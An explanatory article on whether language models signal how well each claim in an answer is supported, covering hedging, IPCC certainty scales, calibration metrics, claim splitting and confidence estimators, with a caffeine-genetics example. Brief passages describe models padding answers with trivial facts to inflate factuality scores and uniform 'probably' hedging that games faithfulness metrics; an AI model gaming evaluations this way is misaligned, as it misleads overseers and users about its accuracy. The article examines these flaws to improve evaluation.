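# Uniform fluent prose and uneven evidence: whether language models signal how well each claim in an answer is supported

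## What does it mean for an answer to hide differences in support?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose. A single answer often contains a dozen or more claims, or statements that a reader could check separately. These claims differ in epistemic status: some are established, some are disputed or tentative, and some concern questions that nobody has studied. Scientists and doctors often mark these differences in their wording, and researchers who work on uncertainty in language models ask whether the models do the same. So far they have mostly compared a claim's wording with its correctness or with the probability that the model assigns to it, neither of which is the same as how much evidence supports the claim.

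The following passage is an illustration, invented in the manner of a chatbot's reply to an athlete who asks about caffeine.

> Caffeine works mainly by blocking adenosine receptors in the brain. How much it improves performance depends on a variant of the CYP1A2 gene, with fast metabolisers gaining more than slow ones. Slow metabolisers on the contraceptive pill get the most from caffeine when they take it two hours before a race.

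Each sentence is a flat statement in the present tense, without a qualifier. The evidence behind them is nowhere near as even.

The claim that caffeine acts on adenosine receptors is well supported. Adenosine is a signalling molecule that promotes sleepiness and reduces activity in the nervous system. Caffeine occupies its receptors, and people feel more alert and find the same exercise less tiring. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank this as the best established of caffeine's mechanisms in their review, *Caffeine as a context-dependent metabolic, perceptual, and recovery modulator in exercise*. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call it "unequivocally established" in *Caffeine and human performance*.

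There is much less evidence for the gene claim. CYP1A2 codes for the liver enzyme that breaks down about 95% of the caffeine a person consumes. People with two copies of the A variant (AA) break caffeine down fast, those with two copies of the C variant (CC) break it down slowly, and those with one of each (AC) fall in between. *Caffeine, CYP1A2 Genotype, and Exercise Performance* (Barreto, Esteves and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 440 participants. Compared with placebo, caffeine improved performance by 0.30 standard deviations in the AA group and 0.16 in the AC group, but worsened it by 0.22 in the CC group.

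The analysis behind that gradient included only 32 slow metabolisers, as Barreto, Esteves and colleagues (2023) report in its preprint, *The Bitter Taste Of COI (ffee)*. The two largest samples, of about 100 athletes each, also disagree. Caffeine made the CC group of 8 athletes perform worse in one, but genotype made no significant difference in the other, which included 9 CC athletes. Differences in dose and waiting time may explain part of the disagreement. When Barreto and colleagues left out the studies whose authors had declared a conflict of interest, mostly ties to genetic testing companies, no significant effect of genotype remained. The gene may still matter, because the exclusion also removed one of the larger groups of slow metabolisers and left little data for detecting a difference.

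Experts interpret this evidence differently. Liang and colleagues write that the gene may moderate the response in endurance events, but they point to the small subgroups and advise against choosing an athlete's caffeine strategy from genetic information alone. *From Single Markers to Polygenic Panels*, a systematic review of genetics in sport, is more favourable and places the link in its second tier of evidence. Leng and colleagues state without qualification that variants of the gene help to explain why some athletes respond to caffeine and others do not. So people, too, can write in an even tone. If a model were trained on all of these texts, its training data would include the gene claim stated with several degrees of confidence.

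The pill claim is an extrapolation from two separate findings. Barreto and colleagues found that slow metabolisers did better when they waited longer after taking caffeine, perhaps 100 to 120 minutes, although this pattern also disappeared once they dropped the studies with conflicts of interest. Oral contraceptives slow the clearance of caffeine, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Acute caffeine ingestion and exercise performance in women*. Together, these findings make a long wait plausible for a slow metaboliser on the pill. But of the 20 trials Zhu and colleagues pooled, with 272 women, only five supplied data on users of hormonal contraceptives, and most did not measure genotype. Neither meta-analysis gives an estimate for slow metabolisers on the pill. The pill claim has the least support of any sentence in the illustration, even though it gives the most precise instruction.

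### Truth, confidence and support

A claim is true or false regardless of what anyone knows or thinks about it. Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is of the claim. Researchers take it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, its internal activity, or the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question. Evidential support is the amount and quality of the evidence for the claim. The three often go together, as they probably do for the receptor claim, so it is easy to mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of another.

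When a question is about the evidence for a claim, a model can be confident in its answer even though the claim has little support. Suppose the athlete asks whether anyone has tested the two-hour rule in slow metabolisers on the pill. A model might assign a very high probability to the answer "no", and be right. That confidence would be about the research literature, and the two-hour rule would still have no direct support. A model may also assign a high probability to the gene claim itself if it was trained on many articles and sales pages that repeat it, though they all rely on the same 32 people. Wording that exactly matched the model's confidence in the gene claim would then mislead the athlete about the evidence.

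A claim can be well supported at one time and later prove false. Many observational studies had linked hormone therapy after the menopause with less heart disease before the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found in 2002 that a combination of oestrogen and progestin gave no such protection. A careful writer in 1995 could have accurately described the protective effect as well supported, even though the claim was false. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, uses such cases to distinguish support from truth. His collection of clinical claims includes 395 once-standard medical practices that randomised trials later overturned. He labels them false, and gives nearly all of them the highest grade for the support they appeared to have before the reversal. Some of these grades are too high, because doctors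 have adopted some standard practices on thin evidence, but the distinction does not depend on exactly how many of the practices were well supported.

A weakly supported claim can also turn out to be true. The two-hour rule is a guess today, even if a trial next year shows that it was correct all along.

### Hedges and disclaimers

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "I think". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) summarises the linguist George Lakoff's 1973 argument that membership of a category is often a matter of degree, and that hedges make the category's boundaries fuzzier or less fuzzy. Bruce Fraser later described hedging as a way for speakers to signal how committed they are to the truth of what they say. With hedges, the caffeine answer might read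 as follows (this example is also invented).

> Caffeine works mainly by blocking adenosine receptors in the brain. A variant of the CYP1A2 gene may change how much caffeine helps an athlete, but the trials include few slow metabolisers and their results conflict. The contraceptive pill slows caffeine clearance, so slow metabolisers on the pill might do better waiting longer between taking caffeine and racing, though I know of no trial that has tested this.

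In this version, "may" and "might" show only some of the differences in support. Phrases that describe the evidence show the rest: few slow metabolisers, conflicting trials, no known test. These phrases matter because "may" alone is ambiguous. It can express the speaker's doubt or the weakness of the evidence, but it can also mean that an effect occurs in some people and not in others, which may itself be well established. For example, shortly after Liang and colleagues call receptor blocking the most established mechanism, they write that through it "caffeine may increase alertness". The hedge is reasonable because the benefit varies with the person and the exercise, but anyone who counted hedges to judge how well their claims are supported would underrate one of the strongest in the review.

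Hedges also convey confidence imprecisely. Terranova and colleagues asked ten native speakers of English to give a lower and an upper bound for how likely an AI model seemed to think its hedged answer was correct. The ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average. Researchers who score a claim's decisiveness, or how certain it sounds, from 0 to 1 therefore reduce a range to one number. The speakers judged only the model's apparent confidence, not how much evidence they thought the answer had.

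A disclaimer is a caution that covers the whole answer, such as "I can make mistakes" or "individual responses vary, so consult a professional". It may be true and useful, but the athlete can't use it to decide which of the three caffeine claims to act on, because it applies equally to all of them. Someone who takes it seriously will trust the receptor claim less than the evidence warrants, and may still trust the pill claim too much. A hedge on the pill claim alone would not cast doubt on the receptor claim.

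### How climate scientists mark each statement

The best-known system for marking certainty statement by statement belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2010 guidance gives authors two scales. For the confidence scale, authors judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They then combine these judgements into one of five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The likelihood scale is for findings to which authors can attach a probability. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, with matching terms for improbable outcomes.

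Neighbouring sentences can be marked with different levels of certainty. The summary of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science describes it as likely that the share of tropical cyclones reaching the major categories has risen over the past four decades. The same paragraph reports low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones of all strengths. Without the second judgement, a journalist might write that cyclones are becoming more common.

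IPCC authors derive "confidence" from evidence and agreement, so the term is much closer to evidential support than to a model's intrinsic confidence. The guidance also allows authors to state a finding as plain fact where the evidence is overwhelming, as they did in 2021 when they called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. An unqualified sentence is informative in such a report because the authors qualify the others. In the first caffeine answer, every sentence is unqualified, so the athlete can't use the lack of a qualifier on the receptor claim to judge how well it is supported.

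Writers can do something similar without a formal scale. *Caffeine, skeletal muscle signalling, and exercise adaptation*, a narrative review, separates two effects of adenosine blocking. It calls the central route to better performance "well supported" and the direct effect on how muscle adapts to training "not yet well tested". A disclaimer on the whole review or a single hedge about adenosine blocking could not have conveyed this difference.

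### Calibration, expected calibration error and AUROC

Researchers can check whether a model's confidence is trustworthy by measuring its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches the share of its claims that are correct. If a model gives ten claims a confidence of 80% and eight are correct, it is well calibrated on those claims. If only five are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

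Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one figure. Researchers sort claims into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct claims in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

$n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of claims, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of claims in the bin that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. For example, if one bin has ten claims at 90% confidence and seven are correct, its gap is 0.2. If a second bin has ten claims at 60% confidence and six are correct, its gap is zero. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is half of 0.2 plus half of zero, or 0.1. A perfect score is 0.

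AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct claim scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

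A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If an answer has ten claims, seven of them correct, and the model gives each one 70% confidence, the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. Like the disclaimer, that confidence is exactly right about the answer as a whole but useless for choosing among the claims. The measures can also move in opposite directions in practice. Terranova and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made confidence taken from the model's probabilities or from repeated answers better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated.

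As researchers usually apply them, all of these measures require each claim to be marked correct or incorrect. Tayebi Arasteh could mark 14,566 of his 45,134 clinical claims this way. He labelled the other 30,568 "truth-uncertain", mostly because they report a single trial or a null result. The gene claim and the pill claim would belong in this group. A test that scores confidence against truth has to leave such claims out, although an even tone is most likely to mislead readers about them.

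## How is a model's confidence in each claim of an answer estimated?

To test a model's confidence claim by claim, researchers split the answer into claims, estimate how confident the model is in each one, check each one against a reference such as Wikipedia, and compare the confidence estimates with the results of the check. This tests whether the model's confidence matches the truth, or at least what the reference states. It doesn't test whether confidence matches how well the evidence supports each claim.

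### Splitting an answer into claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that most later studies use to split an answer into claims. They asked three systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each biography into short claims, each with one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then checked every claim against the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's FActScore is the average share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

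"Supported" means only that Wikipedia backs the claim. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source backs a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these roughly meet both conditions, and they warn against using the method on debatable claims. The claim that a gene determines how much caffeine helps an athlete would meet neither condition, because the trials conflict.

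Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss an answer that says the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once a splitter has removed the word "footballer", a page about another Ann Jansson can seem to confirm the claim. An answer that mixes up two people may therefore pass the check, so *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) groups the claims in each paragraph and checks them all against information about the same person.

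Putting the context back creates the opposite problem. If the claim now includes Jansson's date of birth, a page that confirms the medal but omits the date no longer supports it. In a test with artificial evidence, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that an average of 6% of claims had picked up extra details that could cause this error. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context but scores it separately. It treats "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as a core claim with two qualifiers, so a wrong year loses one point out of three instead of all three. Its scores for 157 biographies differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, only slightly less than those of two older methods. In science, the qualifier is often the most important part of a claim. For example, "Caffeine worsens performance" is a much stronger claim than "caffeine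 worsened performance in slow metabolisers".

Some claims depend on others. If an answer wrongly states that a chemist won a prize, and adds that she spent the prize money on a laboratory, the second claim must be wrong too. Min and colleagues label such claims "irrelevant". *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that an unsupported claim makes the next one more likely to be unsupported too, but that the effect fades almost at once. For mathematical answers, where nearly every step relies on an earlier one, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses GPT-4o to map which claims rely on which.

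A model can also raise its score by padding its answers with claims that are easy to get right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained a small Mistral model to fill its biographies with trivial facts, which raised its FActScore from 54% to 83%. Training it to repeat itself gave 78%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82% with trivial facts. *CORE* proposes a filter that drops claims implied by other claims in the answer and gives more weight to claims a reader could not guess from the topic. With the filter, the padded biographies scored 36% and the repetitive ones 22%, while ordinary biographies lost only about four points. Padding would also improve results on a test of confidence, because a model that repeatedly states with 99% confidence that Joe Biden is a human adds a well-calibrated claim each time.

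Splitters, the methods that divide an answer into claims, differ even on ordinary text. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which different methods found an average of 20 to 33 claims per biography. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) shows that FActScore changes with the splitter, and gives an example in which a splitter turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". It is therefore hard to compare results from studies that use different splitters.

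### Four ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Estimating confidence from these probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model has already calculated them. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of a claim's tokens, or take their geometric mean so that long claims do not score lower just for being long. For example, tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. However, developers of closed models often do not release token probabilities.

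The score partly reflects the choice of words. If a model could equally well write "drowsiness" or "sleepiness", it divides its probability between them and appears less sure of the fact than it is. The score also depends on the preceding text. *LoRU* (2026) compares the probability of the second step in a chain of reasoning with and without the first step. Confidence was higher with the first step in 63.7% of chains, and it shifted even when the first step was wrong. A high probability may therefore mean only that a claim fits what the model has just written.

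To avoid the wording problem, researchers can show the model the claim, ask whether it is true, and read the probability it assigns to the word "True". This method, called P(True), requires an extra call to the model for each claim and usually access to the probabilities.

The second method, sampling consistency, needs only the model's text. Researchers ask the model the same question several more times, with some randomness in its word choice, and count how many of the new answers support the claim. Suppose that 12 of 20 new answers support it, 3 contradict it and 5 do not mention it. Its consistency is 12/20, or 0.60, if the answers that do not mention it count against it, and 12/15, or 0.80, if researchers ignore them. Counting them against the claim works much better in practice, probably because a model that invents a detail seldom invents the same one twice, although this may seem unfair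 to obscure but true details.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many versions of the method on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The best version for each model and question set had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. When the researchers discarded the least consistent half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. The simplest version, which compares each claim directly with each new answer, was always the best or within 0.01 of the best. Checking about 25 claims against 10 new answers takes about 250 comparisons, which a small model can do. The researchers found little benefit from using more than 5 new answers.

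A more elaborate version turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it the same way each time. It rarely reached an AUROC above 0.6, partly because single claims make poor questions. For example, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers (comedian, writer and actress, among others), so a model can vary its answer without making a mistake. The newer *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) combines agreement between answers with a check on faithfulness within each answer.

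A third option is to ask the model for a number, either a rating from 0 to 10 for a finished claim or a probability for each claim as it writes. This works with any chatbot and requires one short call per claim, or a few extra tokens if the number comes with the answer. However, the number is also generated text, so the model may have learned what confident people usually write without having a good estimate of its own accuracy.

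The fourth method uses a classifier, often called a probe, to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. Researchers collect answers they can mark as right or wrong, record the model's activity for each one, typically in its last layer, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then score a new claim in a single pass, which takes little compute, but the method requires access to the inside of the model and a supply of marked examples. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), for instance, drew 2,000 training questions from each of four question sets. Since the training labels record truth, a probe may find signs of correctness that the model never uses in generating its answer. The word "confidence" therefore describes a probe's output more loosely than it describes token probabilities.

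Xia and colleagues also describe how any of these estimates can mislead. They simulated an estimator that scored answers using only the difficulty of each question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would both look impressive. Such an estimator would give every claim in an answer the same score. They also tested real estimators on short answers from 11 models. Most gave steady scores when the prompt or the wording of the answer changed, but did poorly at giving different scores to answers with different meanings.

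### Good calibration for answers, poor calibration for claims

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic checker. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether they support the claim. For each system, the best version of the checker came within two percentage points of the human FActScore. This result supports using the checker for averages more than for single claims. If it wrongly passes one claim and wrongly fails another, the average stays right, but a claim-level test of confidence would include two wrong verdicts.

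*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) applies the whole procedure to seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered 1,140 questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and described 7,917 subjects from real conversations with chatbots (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia and Google Search. The researchers reviewed 30 samples by hand and estimated that the splitting and checking had an error rate of 6.4%.

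They scored each claim in five ways. Two used sampling consistency, which compares the claim with 20 new answers, and either counted or ignored the answers that didn't mention it. Two used P(True), with or without the topic of the answer, and the fifth asked the model for a rating from 0 to 10. Sampling consistency did best overall when it counted answers that didn't mention the claim, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 for the three smallest models. It took 1.3 hours for 500 answers, compared with half an hour for the methods that question the model about its own claims. Its ECE was usually around 0.1, so its scores would often be about ten percentage points off if read as probabilities.

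The researchers then averaged the scores within each answer and compared the average with the share of correct claims. The models appeared much better calibrated on this response-level measure. The table lists the claim-level ECE and then the response-level ECE for the smallest Qwen2 model.

| Estimator | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency, counting silence | 0.109 / 0.054 | 0.063 / 0.020 | 0.095 / 0.065 |
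| P(True), with the topic | 0.265 / 0.148 | 0.139 / 0.039 | 0.172 / 0.040 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.415 / 0.407 | 0.035 / 0.044 | 0.082 / 0.091 |

On WildHallu, P(True) is off by four points for whole responses but by 17 points for single claims. Across the three smallest models, the claim-level error is larger in 41 of 45 such comparisons, and in the four exceptions the difference is under one percentage point. But the gap depends on the estimator, since ratings from 0 to 10 have about the same error at both levels.

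An invented answer with four claims shows how averaging can hide errors.

| | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Claim 2 | 0.90 | No |
| Claim 3 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Claim 4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Whole answer | 0.75 on average | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |

Average confidence across the whole answer equals its accuracy. But only one of the two claims at 0.90 is correct, while both claims at 0.60 are, so each pair is off by 0.40 and the claim-level ECE is 0.40. The scores are too high for the first pair and too low for the second, and these errors cancel in the average. The AUROC is only 0.17 because the one false claim is tied for the highest score. A reader who checked only the two claims with the lowest confidence would find both true and miss the false one.

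On biographies, the 0-to-10 rating was better calibrated in larger models, while sampling consistency hardly changed with model size. The rating's ECE fell from 0.268 for the small Llama 3 model to 0.106 for the large one, and it also fell in the other two model families. The two kinds of method make partly different errors, since combining them helped. For the small Llama 3 model on biographies, the best combination had an ECE of 0.041, compared with 0.100 for sampling consistency alone and 0.268 for the rating alone.

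Estimators even disagreed about which part of an answer was least certain. When the researchers asked the model about its own claims, confidence fell steadily towards the end of the answer, but consistency across samples was lowest in the middle. The researchers suggest that models open and close with general remarks, such as that a person is famous, which recur in every sample. If so, high consistency partly reflects how general a claim is. Min and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as biographies went on, which fits the steady decline better.

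All seven models are older and much weaker than current ones. Bouchard and colleagues tested somewhat newer models and still found that claim-level scores rarely had an ECE below 0.1, so the problem was not limited to small open models.

### An audit of self-reported confidence

Newer models can be good at rating their own short answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence score together, without the special training that other researchers have used to teach this. The researchers then drew three more answers to each question and counted how many matched the first. After they corrected marking errors and dropped one disputed question, stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC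 of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement with the extra answers was less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

The figures are lower partly because three extra answers allow only four possible scores, so many questions tie. Some errors were also very stable. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, and for four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. The same happened with two of Sonnet's eight errors. The repeated errors included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance.

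Sampling can only expose errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a model has learned a misconception, a hundred more samples will mostly repeat it. Because the samples all come from the same model, their agreement is not independent evidence that a claim is true.

Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite ranking on long answers, with stated confidence doing worse than the best forms of sampling consistency. But they also used different models, more samples and a finer measure of agreement, so answer length may not explain the difference. Neither method has been shown to be better in general.

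Stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and used two equivalent prompts, one asking for the probability that an answer was right and the other for the probability that it was wrong. Confidence scores shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For between 4% and 9% of answers, the score crossed 0.8, so an application that showed a warning below that level would have shown or omitted it for these answers depending only on the prompt's wording.

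How the answers were marked mattered almost as much. Automatic marking put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86% and Sonnet's at 88%, but the corrected figures were 90.9% and 91.9%. In one case, the reference answer wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model correctly answered eight. When a confident correct answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. The researchers rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked correct would have stayed in the results and made the models look better than they were.

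For longer text, Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Sonnet 5 compared the 100 claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidence scores. The researchers then rechecked the 20 claims it had marked as contradicted and overturned 15 of those verdicts. In the final count, Wikipedia supported 83 claims and contradicted five, and 12 could not be settled either way. Mean confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones, and the AUROC for separating the two groups by confidence was 0.884.

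Average confidence was lower for the contradicted claims, as it should be, but the gap is small and one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90. Because there are only five, a single rating of 0.40 instead of 0.90 would have lowered their average by 0.10, which is more than the gap. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary answers, because the model wrote a list of separate claims on request and could choose facts it knew well.

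## How is wording compared with a model's confidence?

To judge an answer's tone, researchers need a measure of how certain each claim sounds as well as an estimate of the model's confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure that much later work builds on. They define a claim's decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give to the claim being true, judging only by the answer's wording and ignoring anything they already know about the subject. "Barack Obama was born in 1961" has a decisiveness near 1, while "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" has a much lower one.

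If $D_i$ is the decisiveness of claim $i$ and $C_i$ is the model's intrinsic confidence in it, the faithfulness of an answer with $n$ claims is

$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|D_i-C_i\right|$$

A score of 1 means that the wording of every claim exactly matches the model's confidence in it. Hedging a high-confidence claim lowers the score as much as stating a low-confidence claim flatly, provided the gap between wording and confidence is the same size.

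This score doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, and Yona and colleagues defend that choice. If a model has learned a conspiracy theory from its training data and is confident in it, a hedge that matched the theory's slim chance of being true would misreport the model's confidence. They also point out that a model that can't tell its correct claims from its incorrect ones could only be calibrated by hedging them all equally, which would help nobody. These are good reasons to measure faithfulness separately, but most readers want to know whether the theory is true, and a flat statement of it would get full marks. The score doesn't depend on evidence either, so a model that was confident in the caffeine gene claim could state it as fact and be perfectly faithful.

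### The first results

Yona and colleagues put short factual questions to five models from Google and OpenAI, the strongest of which were Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. Some were questions that real users had asked, and others were about obscure people and works, such as who wrote the screenplay of a little-known film. Nearly every answer contained a single claim. Gemini Ultra scored how decisively each claim was worded. To measure the model's confidence in a claim, the researchers drew 20 more answers to the same question and subtracted the share that contradicted the claim from 1.

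The models never hedged when the prompt didn't tell them to, although even the most confident of them had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on the obscure questions. When the prompt told them to hedge if they were unsure, they hedged some answers, but these were often ones they were confident in, and they still gave many uncertain answers without hedging. The instruction could also change the answer itself. One model named Harold Pinter, without hedging, when asked who wrote the film *The Dress*. When the prompt included the instruction and some sample answers, the model replied that the writer was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam.

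Averaging $F$ over all the questions can make a model that is usually confident look more faithful than it is. Suppose a model never hedges, and its confidence is 0.95 in 90 answers and 0.25 in the other ten. Because $D$ is always 1, $F$ equals $C$ for every answer, and the average is 0.88, so the model would look faithful even though it stated all ten doubtful answers as fact.

Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average $F$ within each bin, and then average those results with equal weight. The ten doubtful answers together count as much as the 90 sure ones, so the average over the two occupied bins is 0.60. A model that never hedged and had answers spread through all ten bins would score 0.50.

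Without special instructions, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best result with an instruction to hedge was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the obscure questions, but adding sample answers to the same instruction lowered that score to 0.53. The researchers left out questions that a model declined to answer (10% under the plain instruction to hedge), so a model got no credit for declining.

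Much stronger models have since replaced all five, but scores have not changed much. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Equal weighting can make a model's score too low when some bins are empty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) considers a model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1 and whose wording matches it perfectly. If researchers fill each of the six empty bins with a default of 0.5, that model scores only 0.70. The paper proposes a revised measure, cMFG*, which puts the same number of answers in each bin, weights each bin by the range of confidence it covers, and leaves out confidence levels the model never has.

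### A lukewarm tone can beat an informative one

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adapts the method to answers with several claims by splitting each answer into claims and comparing each one with the full text of the resampled answers. Samples that don't mention a claim matter more here, because Yona and colleagues' rule subtracts only for contradictions. If 12 of 20 new answers support a claim, 3 contradict it, and 5 don't mention it, a flat statement of the claim loses 0.15 under their rule, but would lose 0.40 if omissions also counted against it.

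The score has a more basic problem when it averages over claims that differ in confidence. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 in the claim that caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, 0.60 in the gene claim and 0.30 in the claim about slow metabolisers on the pill. The table gives the decisiveness of each claim in four invented versions of the answer.

| Wording | Receptor claim (C = 0.95) | Gene claim (C = 0.60) | Pill claim (C = 0.30) | Faithfulness |
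|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured throughout | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Lukewarm throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Right order, but too assured | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Wrong order | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In the assured version the gaps are 0, 0.35 and 0.65, which average 0.33 and give a score of 0.67. In the lukewarm version they are 0.35, 0 and 0.30, which average 0.22 and give a score of 0.78. The lukewarm version scores highest of the four, but an athlete reading it could not tell which claim was weak. An athlete reading the third version would at least learn which claim to doubt most, but that version scores lower. Even the version that sounds more certain of the weakest claim than of the others scores higher than the assured one.

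Among answers with a single tone, the one that matches the median confidence always scores best, because the median minimises the average absolute gap. A developer who trained a model only to raise this score might therefore get a model that says "probably" about everything.

The same weakness affects cMFG. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, which is right for a model that always sounds certain. But if confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always uses the same decisiveness $d$ scores

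$$\mathrm{cMFG}=\tfrac{1}{2}+d(1-d)$$

This is 0.75 when $d$ is 0.5. People typically read "probably" as a probability of about 0.70, so a model that put "probably" in front of every answer would score about 0.71, slightly more than the best of the 40 results that Yona and colleagues report. A cMFG between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model's wording follows its confidence at all. Yona and colleagues' plots of decisiveness against confidence for two of their best results are better evidence, and they show a weak relationship.

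Uninformative wording can score even higher with cMFG*. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 and its decisiveness is always 0.8, the average gap between them is 0.1 and the score is 0.90.

To find out whether a model marks its weaker claims, evaluators must also check whether $D$ rises and falls with $C$ within an answer. They could compare claims in pairs, as AUROC does, and measure how often the claim with higher confidence also sounds more certain, counting ties as half. The third version of the caffeine answer would score 1, the fourth 0, and the two even-toned versions 0.5. This measure can't replace $F$, because the third version still makes the pill claim sound much too certain. It also ignores the size of the differences, so an answer whose claims had decisiveness of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 would score 1 if their confidence followed the same order, even though no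 reader would notice the differences in wording.

### Do models have a consistent code of their own?

Decisiveness depends on how people read hedges. A model could use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, for example whenever its confidence was about 0.9. It would score badly on faithfulness, but a program given that mapping could convert its hedges back into confidence levels. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges this consistently across 11 sets of questions.

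They calculate what they call the marker internal confidence of each hedge. This is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge, within one set of questions:

$$\mathrm{MIC}_E=\frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s\in S_E}C(s)$$

Here $S_E$ is the set of sentences that contain the hedge $E$. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, with confidence of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value of "I think" is 0.7. Liu and Cohan prompted the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. They kept only hedges that appeared at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a hedge of its own.

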